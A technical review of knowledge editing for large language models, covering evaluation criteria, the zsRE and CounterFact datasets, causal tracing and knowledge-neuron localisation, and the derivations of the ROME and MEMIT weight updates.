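# Explainable and Efficient Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models

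## What a knowledge edit is and what it must achieve

Knowledge editing techniques change what a trained language model outputs about one fact while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it learns facts from its training text. Some of what it learns is wrong, and some goes out of date, such as when a country elects a new president. An edit alters the model, or something attached to it, so that it gives the new answer to questions about the fact.

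The obvious alternatives to knowledge editing are retraining and retrieval. Retraining a large model to fix one sentence takes far too much time and computing power. Fine-tuning, a little further training on new examples, takes less of both but tends to overfit to those examples and damage other things the model has learned. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and uses a search component to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, point out that these documents often contain irrelevant material and that retrieval gives no fine control over which piece of information changes. Models also sometimes ignore information in the prompt. A successful change to the weights is precise and is included in every later copy of the model.

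### The parts of a transformer that matter here

The models in question are nearly all transformers of the GPT type. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which much of this research began, has 48 layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

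$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, or hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The contribution $a$ comes from attention, the only mechanism that moves information between positions. In a GPT-type model, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. So in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", anything the last word's vector contains about the tower must have arrived through attention.

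The other contribution, $m$, comes from the feed-forward layer, which processes every position separately. It does so in two steps:

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{\text{out}}\,k.$$

The function $\gamma$ rescales the vector, the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands it into a longer one, and $\sigma$ suppresses the coordinates that come out negative. The result $k$ is the layer's inner activation. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps $k$ back to a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream. A neuron consists of one coordinate of $k$ and the column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that it multiplies. The larger the coordinate, the more of that column the layer adds.

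Editing papers usually call $k$ the key and $m$ the value, because $W_{\text{out}}$ behaves somewhat like a lookup table that returns a particular value for a particular key. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) If the key represents "Eiffel Tower" and the value represents "is in Paris", changing $W_{\text{out}}$ could make the same key return "is in Rome". Most methods that edit weights are based on this analogy.

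### An edit and its four tests

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris). To query a model for the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the model continues with the object. An edit replaces the object with a new one, $o^*$. On the web page for their paper, Meng and colleagues edit a model to output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The new fact is deliberately false because a model is unlikely to have learned the answer "Rome" from its training data.

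The minimum requirement is edit success, which means that the model now answers "Rome" to the prompt used for the edit. This proves little by itself, because a model can learn to repeat one sentence. Generalisation requires the same answer to a reworded prompt, such as "In which city would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower?"

Portability is a harder requirement because the edited model must combine the new fact with one it already knows. When asked which country the tower is in, it should answer "Italy", which depends on knowing that Rome is in Italy. Yao, Wang and colleagues introduced this test as "portability" in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), and credited Jacques Thibodeau's forum post *But is it really in Rome?* (2022) with a similar requirement. In their example, the edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model is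 then asked which city he lived in as a student.

The final requirement is locality, which means that the edit must leave other facts unchanged, such as the Louvre being in Paris. The Louvre is a good test because it resembles the tower. Meng and colleagues choose such similar subjects, reasoning that their internal vectors lie close to the edited subject's, so a clumsy edit will also change facts about them.

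An edit can pass one test and fail another, as two edits by Meng and colleagues show. Both made the model answer "Rome" to the original prompt about the Eiffel Tower. After an edit to a feed-forward layer, the model also placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. After an edit to the attention weights, it wrote that the Eiffel Tower "is right across from the Eiffel Tower".

Some papers call edit success "efficacy" or "reliability" and call locality "specificity", but the core tests are still in use. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses edit success, generalisation and locality, and *SCAN* (2026) adds a check of general ability on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but neither includes portability.

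### The formal goal, and where an edit's scope ends

Formal definitions differ in detail, as *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) remarks, but most resemble the one in Yao and colleagues. Let $f$ be the original model, $f'$ the edited one, and $(x_e, y_e)$ the edit prompt with its new answer. Then

$$f'(x) = y_e \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } I, \qquad f'(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } O.$$

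The set $I$ is the edit's scope, which contains the edit prompt and closely related inputs. The set $O$ contains the inputs unrelated to the edit.

The question about the country does not fit this formula, which requires the answer "Rome" if the question belongs to $I$ and still "France" if it belongs to $O$. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a separate set of reasoning questions, each with its own correct answer. The problem is worse for Zhang, Yao and colleagues, whose definition requires all knowledge except the edited piece to stay the same. Taken literally, this rules out the portability that they later test.

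Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, give a better definition, in which the scope contains every input whose true answer the edit affects, whatever the new answer is. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, the scope includes "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM". But they concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous" and let a dataset of examples define it, so in practice the people who build the dataset decide an edit's scope.

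Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that even the most carefully built datasets would not remove the ambiguity. Philosophers have worked for decades on how a rational agent should revise its beliefs, without agreeing on a theory, and model editing faces the same problem. One difficulty is that a new fact is often consistent with many possible worlds. For example, if Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American or both be Canadian.

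An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that engineers moved the tower there last year or that Gustave Eiffel originally built it there. The tower would have been the centrepiece of the 1889 Paris exhibition only in the first case. The edit request contains just a prompt and an answer, so it doesn't specify which case is meant. Hase and colleagues list this missing context as a separate problem, along with the model's background beliefs, because two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started from different assumptions.

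Synthetic data was needed to determine exactly what probabilities an edited model should assign. A language model was trained from scratch on generated sentences with known dependencies between facts (for example, where a person studied makes some occupations more likely). A Bayesian model fitted to the same data provided the correct probabilities, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from them.

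Everyone agrees that a rewording falls within an edit's scope and that a question about the Louvre falls outside it. The cases in between are harder to decide, and they affect scores a good deal. SERAC, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a new question falls within the scope of one of them. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) found that SERAC preserved the old behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of questions about the edited subject that were unrelated to the edit. For the tower, that would be a question about its height. The classifier had probably learned to react to the subject's name.

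### One edit, a batch, a sequence

In single editing, the simplest setting, the experimenter makes one edit, tests the model, and undoes the edit before making the next. Yao and colleagues describe this as the default procedure. It is convenient for research but doesn't match what a user would want.

Batch editing puts many facts into the model in one weight change. Sequential editing applies edits one after another, each starting from the model produced by the previous edit. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) writes the model after edit $i$ as $f_i = K(f_{i-1}, (x_i, y_i))$, where $K$ is the editing method. A user could combine the two settings by adding a batch of a hundred facts every week.

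Locality is more demanding when a model is edited repeatedly, because each new edit must also preserve the earlier ones. If one edit changes the model's location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome and a later edit changes its location for the Louvre to Berlin, the later edit must not change the tower's location back to Paris.

### What the zsRE and CounterFact datasets contain

Two datasets dominate the field. The first, zsRE (for "zero-shot relation extraction"), is a question-answering set that researchers adapted for editing. A record holds a question, a rewording, the answer to insert and one unrelated question. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the purpose, has 21,919 records. Each contains an edit request with the true and the false object, two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is correct. It also has open-ended prompts that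 invite the model to write a passage, plus Wikipedia texts to compare the passage with. One record of each looks like this beside the tower:

| Test | The tower | A zsRE record | A CounterFact record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of → Rome | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? → 1958 | The headquarters of Gazi University is in → Glasgow |
| Generalisation | In which city would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower? → Rome | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? → 1958 | Gazi University is headquartered in → Glasgow |
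| Portability | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? → Italy | None originally | No direct question; "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" comes closest |
| Locality | Which city is the Louvre in? → Paris | When did the wave hill walk off end → 16 August 1975 | The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in → Ankara |

The locality rows differ a lot. The zsRE example pairs a Swiss tank with an unrelated Australian strike, and Meng and colleagues found that zsRE's unrelated questions barely detect damage to a model. Yao and colleagues later added portability questions to zsRE.

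The datasets also differ in that zsRE records carry true answers, whereas CounterFact inserts falsehoods that the model rated as unlikely before the edit. Zhang, Yao and colleagues consider counterfactual edits harder for that reason, but Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting a falsehood was easier than correcting a model's mistake. The disagreement matters because correcting mistakes is much of what people want editing for, and CounterFact contains no corrections. Some of CounterFact's records are also dubious as facts. One gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", though Hase and colleagues found 13 professions for him in a Google search.

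### Families of methods and their four costs

Fine-tuning methods continue ordinary training on the new fact, usually updating only one layer. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn an edit request into a weight change. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME (Meng et al.) and its successor MEMIT pick a place in the network, then compute a change there. Another family adds a few neurons or a small table to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Memory-based methods such as SERAC store the edits outside the original model and retrieve them when a query comes in.

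An editing method can be efficient in four ways, and a method that is efficient in one may be inefficient in another. The first way is to need little one-off preparation before the first edit. Yao and colleagues needed over 7 hours to train MEND on zsRE and over 36 to train SERAC. ROME and MEMIT need no training, but they need statistics about the model's typical keys, which can also take hours or days to collect.

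MEND, however, takes less time per edit. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten zsRE edits took MEND about half a second and ROME 183 seconds. At those rates, MEND's total time, including training, would fall below ROME's after roughly 1,400 edits, or sooner if ROME's preparation is also counted. Absolute times depend heavily on the set-up. Meng and colleagues report about 2 seconds per ROME edit on the smaller GPT-2 XL with a newer graphics card.

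A method can run only if it fits in the available GPU memory. Training MEND took more than 60 GB. Yao and colleagues tested MEMIT on batches of 1,000 edits but stopped at 100 for fine-tuning, SERAC and MEND because larger batches needed more memory than they had.

Finally, an edit can add computation to every later query. Weight edits like ROME's add none, because the edited matrix stays the same size. SERAC must compare every incoming question with its stored edits, and methods that put the new facts into the prompt make every prompt longer. Timings that cover only the edit itself leave out this added computation. In 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no work that compared editing methods with computation held equal.

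### Three meanings of "explainable"

An explanation can describe where a model stores a fact before an edit. *Explainable and Efficient Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. Its method, ECE, gives each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much the neuron contributes to an answer, and edits the neurons with the highest scores.

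An explanation can also concern what the edit changed. For a method like ROME, subtracting the original matrix from the edited one shows how each weight changed, but not whether the model now treats the Eiffel Tower as a building in Rome or merely produces "Rome" after the words "Eiffel Tower".

Explainability can also mean keeping a readable record of the edits. SERAC's memory stores each edit as the text the user supplied, so an auditor can read the list and delete an entry. A model's weights contain no such readable list after ten thousand ROME-style edits. The operator can keep a separate log, but can't tell from it which edits still work. SERAC neither examines nor changes the original model, so an auditor can't use its list to find where that model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

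## Finding the parameters that hold a fact

A locate-then-edit method first selects a few of a model's billions of weights to change. The candidates are usually in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

The idea that these layers work as a memory owes most to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

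$$m = \sum_i k_i\, v_i, \qquad k_i = \sigma(u_i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $u_i$ is row $i$ of the input matrix and $v_i$ is column $i$ of the output matrix. The coefficient $k_i$ is large if $x$ resembles $u_i$. Geva and colleagues call each $u_i$ a key and each $v_i$ a value, so each neuron is a separate small memory. In ROME, the whole vector $k$ is one key, so a single fact can involve thousands of neurons.

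To see what the neurons respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model. They retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower nine layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning, and one neuron in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

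The values were harder to interpret. Each $v_i$ gives some next words higher scores than others, so Geva and colleagues checked whether its top-scoring word matched the word that followed the text that most strongly activated the neuron. In the first ten layers, the two words almost never matched. In higher layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority of neurons. A typical text also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron.

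So the neurons are readable to some degree. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a follow-up, compares them with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into readable features. But detecting a topic like "television shows" is very different from holding a specific fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

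### Causal tracing, run by run

Meng and colleagues looked for facts by interfering with the model while it answered. Their method, causal tracing, takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves the hidden state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and the model usually loses the answer.
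3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its saved clean version and lets the later layers carry on from there.

If the answer comes back, the restored state carried something the model needed. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o]$ after restoring state $h$. Then

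$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the top layers also had strong effects, which was expected because the model reads out its answer there, but the middle-layer site was a new finding.

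Meng and colleagues next restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered 1.6. They then froze the feed-forward outputs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers now did little, while restoring higher layers still worked, so the effect of the early states depends on the middle feed-forward layers.

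From this they proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

Later evidence still points to the same site. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found it in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

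The method has two limits. First, a single layer contributes little, so experimenters restore a block of adjacent layers when they trace feed-forward or attention contributions, and a peak "at layer 15" means a block around layer 15. Second, tracing restores activations and doesn't change the weights. A restored vector could bring back "Seattle" because it contains the location, or because it identifies the Space Needle and lets later layers look up the location.

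### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched at a finer scale. They worked with BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and gave each neuron an attribution score with a technique called integrated gradients. If $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is $w$, the score is

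$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, the method raises the activation from zero to its normal level $\bar w$ in 20 steps, measures at each step how sensitive the answer is to the neuron, and multiplies the average by $\bar w$.

Dai and colleagues then cut down the list with two thresholds. For each prompt, they kept neurons scoring at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. Of these, they kept the neurons that appeared for more than 70% of several wordings of the same fact, reasoning that a neuron tied to one wording has more to do with grammar or vocabulary. They adjusted the 70% threshold until an average of two to five neurons remained. The resulting average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore mostly a product of the procedure and does not show that BERT needs only four neurons to store a fact.

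Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the neurons were selected by nearly the same measure. The integral above equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. A more independent test used fresh web text, where the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that contained both subject and answer (with the answer masked) and 0.019 on passages that contained only the subject.

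Dai and colleagues also tried editing facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the output weights of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons the same way.

Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results need not conflict, because Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, and causal tracing also finds its late site at the position where GPT-2 XL produces its answer.

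### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same search on grammar, looking for the neurons behind BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". They found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. By their measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same layers. Suppressing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" often comes before plural nouns but isn't plural itself, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together.

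The suppression also flipped at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite edit success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for the knowledge-neuron method, depending on the model and dataset. An answer can easily remain the most probable one after a 29% relative drop in its probability.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The grammar result alone doesn't establish this, since a memory could hold both facts and grammatical habits. The low success rates are the more serious problem for model editing. Niu and colleagues also found that the early and late sites of causal tracing blurred together on grammar prompts and were missing for many individual facts. Averages across facts, like those of Park and Jo, still show both sites, but the pattern can be absent for the particular fact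 an editor wants to change.

### Hase et al.: does the trace predict where an edit works?

By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on traces averaged across facts. But the traces of individual facts often peak elsewhere, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If a trace shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where that fact's trace is strong. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction separately for each fact.

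They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact they traced the feed-forward layers in blocks of five and recorded, for each layer, the fraction of the lost probability that restoration recovered. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, from the first to the last of GPT-J's 28. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

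$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^*) - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}.$$

In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects low scores at the last layer. But tracing also added little where scores varied more. For ROME's success on reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and the trace added 2.4 points. For fine-tuning a single layer, the layer explained 75.6% of the variation in rewrite score, and the trace added 0.2 points.

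Hase and colleagues then gave tracing several more chances, by changing the editing problem until it resembled tracing itself. They tried each version with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers:

| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Insert a false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Insert the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
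| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Only fact forcing shows much of a relationship, and nobody needs it in practice. The erasure row is the most informative, because a fact's location should matter most when the task is to remove it. The main conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, the zsRE dataset, a different localisation method that zeroes activations, and the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

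Causal tracing still helped with the choice of token. Hase and colleagues point out that it drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their negative result concerns the choice of layer.

### Why edits work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing where a representation carries a fact during a run is a different problem from choosing where an edit will best alter the output. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may be able to override what several others contribute.

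*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) supports this with later evidence from questions whose answers change over time. It identified the layer where copying in a hidden state from a prompt with a time cue changed the answer most reliably. It also tested adding a learned, fixed correction to the hidden state, both at that layer and at an early layer where copying had almost no effect. Adding the correction at the early layer fixed at least as many unseen cases in all four models, and in Mistral it fixed 45.1%, against 32.4% at the other layer. These corrections changed activations, so they don't show that weight edits behave the same way, but the gap between reading and overwriting is the one Hase and colleagues describe.

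*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a reason to expect that gap for ROME too. In GPT-2 XL's middle layers, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to changing activations along one direction. Such a change can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, even when the direction relies on a part of the activation that normally has no influence on the output. The paper predicts that a working edit will probably be possible in every feed-forward layer between two components that pass a feature along, whether or not that layer recalls the fact. If so, a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

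*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation but argues that causal tracing favours the components that extract an answer over those that look it up, which makes edits less robust. Its weight counts fit the first part of that claim, because edits placed by tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. The counts can't show that the paper's own choice of location is better, since that choice is defined as the lookup weights. The paper's argument is still the most promising reply to Hase and colleagues, because it predicts that location will affect robustness even where it doesn't affect edit success.

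On the standard measures of side effects, choosing layers by tracing has shown little benefit so far. In Hase and colleagues' regressions, traces added less than 3 points for rewordings and at most 2 for neighbouring subjects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3, and edit success was 95.22 and 94.77 respectively. Tracing gained about four points on the paper's finer generalisation test but lost more than two on the matching locality test. The last layers are also a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did at the end of GPT-J.

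### Facts outside the usual layers

If tracing can miss the best layer, it could also have led to editing methods that neglect whole modules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced Qwen2.5-7B and found the familiar feed-forward effect in the middle layers, but also a strong attention effect in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last subject tokens. They took this to mean that attention also stores facts. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, updates both kinds of module and scales each update by the module's share of the total tracing effect. Attention's share is 30% in Qwen2.5 and 10% in Mistral-7B.

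The gains are mostly small. After 500 zsRE edits in one batch, IntAttn-Edit reached 92.1% edit success on Qwen2.5, against 91.1% for MEMIT, which edits only feed-forward layers. On Mistral the figures were 86.2% and 83.6%. Liu and colleagues describe their method as the best at every batch size on zsRE, but in their own results for 300 edits on Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit, another feed-forward method, scored a point higher.

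These results don't settle whether attention stores anything. Early attention combines the pieces of a name into one representation, and restoring it after noise could help just by repairing the name. Applying the same update to attention layers with weak traces would help test this, but Liu and colleagues' main experiments don't include that comparison. They varied how much of the update went to attention and found that a moderate share worked best, which supports editing both modules but not the choice of layers 2–4. The effect may also be limited to some models. Park and Jo saw early attention effects in Qwen2.5 and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights, but report none in Llama 3 or its diffusion counterpart.

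Questions that need two facts complicate the search further. To name the country where an athlete's sport began, a model must first work out the sport, which the question never mentions. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "query neurons" represent this middle step and activate "value neurons" in later layers, which promote the final answer.

They tested this in GPT-J by switching off the top 100 query neurons in one layer. Performance on two-step questions fell by 46% when the neurons were in layer 16 and by 62% when they were in layer 18. The number of active value neurons dropped from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while value neurons elsewhere changed little. This is good evidence for a chain, since general damage should have affected the others too.

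The evidence has two weaknesses, though. Yang and colleagues report no random control for the two-step result. They did run one in a separate experiment on particular kinds of fact, where GPT-J lost 9.5% of its accuracy when 1% of its neurons were removed at random and over 90% when the most important 1% were removed. They also place some of GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, but GPT-J has only 28 layers, so their layer numbers need checking before anyone uses them for editing. If the chain exists, a search that uses only direct questions can miss neurons the model needs for reasoning with the fact. Whether editing those neurons helps has to be judged from ACE's scores after editing.

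### What a location result permits

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that the controls are easy to get wrong. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in general, not single facts, by editing attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. An earlier method had selected 16 of a model's 1,024 heads as the location of truthfulness. Changing activations in that method's own way worked clearly better on the selected heads than on random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). But when Wang and Veitch optimised the change separately for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one. Of 24 heads drawn at random and tested singly, five worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model.

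The same doubt applies to the random neurons that Dai and colleagues tested. Those neurons failed under one fixed procedure, but a procedure tuned for them might have worked.

An editor can therefore treat a traced layer or a high-scoring neuron only as a candidate. The last subject token is a good default position. In both diffusion models that Park and Jo tested, edits worked best there and much worse after the subject had ended. The layer should be chosen by trial on a sample of facts, with the same editing method tuned separately at each layer and scored on edit success, rewordings and neighbouring subjects. Park and Jo chose their layers by direct measurement for this reason. Such a trial need not take longer than tracing. By Hase and colleagues' figures, editing their 652 facts at eight layers with one method takes about eight hours on one graphics card, while tracing the same facts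 takes about twelve.

The right control depends on the claim. A claim that a particular layer matters needs a comparison with neighbouring layers and a few distant ones. A claim about neurons needs a comparison with an equal number of random neurons from the same layer, and a claim about attention needs one with attention layers that have weak traces. Even if an edit outperforms all of these controls, that shows only that its location is a good place to edit. To learn which components produce the new answer, researchers have to examine the model again after the edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) does this by comparing successful edits with failed ones.

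## Computing the weight change for a fact

After picking a layer and a token, a locate-then-edit method calculates how to change the layer's output matrix, $W$, so that the subject's key returns a new value. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) reads the key from the model, searches for a suitable value, and then solves for the new weights. Only the last step uses a formula. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) does the same for thousands of facts at once.

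### Reading the key

ROME reads the key $k$ at the last token of the subject. The key varies with the text that comes before the subject, so Meng and colleagues average it over 20 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name. Without the random texts, ROME's combined score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of edit success, generalisation and locality) falls slightly, from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer texts or more of them adds almost nothing.

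These texts stop at the subject, so the key contains nothing about the relation. The words "is located in the city of" come after "Tower" and can't affect its vector. The edited matrix will therefore return nearly the same new value whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its height, so anything specific to the city has to be in the value.

### Searching for the value

No formula gives the value, so ROME finds it by gradient descent. It freezes the model's weights, replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with an adjustable vector $z$, and changes $z$ in small steps to reduce

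$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big).$$

$P_z$ is the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, $x_j$ are the random texts, and $p$ is the edit prompt. The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more likely. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the model's predictions for the prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", have moved from the original ones. It is meant to keep the model treating the Eiffel Tower as a tower. ROME takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05.

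The protection sometimes fails. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift".

This search does not depend on knowing how the model represents locations. Many different vectors would produce "Rome", and gradient descent stops at one of them. So the explanation from causal tracing helps to choose where to make the edit, but the content of the edit comes from the same sort of optimisation as fine-tuning. The search adjusts one vector (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL), whereas fine-tuning adjusts a matrix of about ten million weights.

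### ROME's update

With the key and the value $v$ in hand, the matrix is off by $r = v - Wk$, the residual. ROME requires a weight change $\Delta$ that closes this gap exactly while disturbing the old keys as little as possible. If the old keys are the columns of a matrix $K_0$, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k = r.$$

The norm adds up the squared changes in what the matrix returns for old keys. To solve the problem, introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and write $C = K_0K_0^T$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k^T$, so $\Delta = \Lambda k^T C^{-1}$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\Lambda = r / (k^T C^{-1} k)$, and therefore

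$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}.$$

The weight change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit can also affect other facts, because it changes the output for any other key $k'$ by $r$ times $k^TC^{-1}k' / k^TC^{-1}k$. If this ratio is 0.6 for the Louvre's key, the output for that key changes by 60% of the change meant for the tower.

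### MEMIT's update

ROME's formula handles one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the exact constraint and treat old and new facts as a single least-squares problem. Let $K_1$ hold the new keys as columns and $V_1$ their target values, with $V_0$ holding the values for the old keys:

$$\text{minimise } \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2.$$

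Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit for the old pairs, which by the standard condition for least squares means $WK_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$. The same condition for the combined problem is

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = V_0K_0^T + V_1K_1^T.$$

Subtracting the first condition from the second removes $V_0$ and leaves

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^T (K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1.$$

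The assumption about training holds automatically if $V_0$ is defined as the values $W$ currently returns for the old keys, so it is less restrictive than it sounds.

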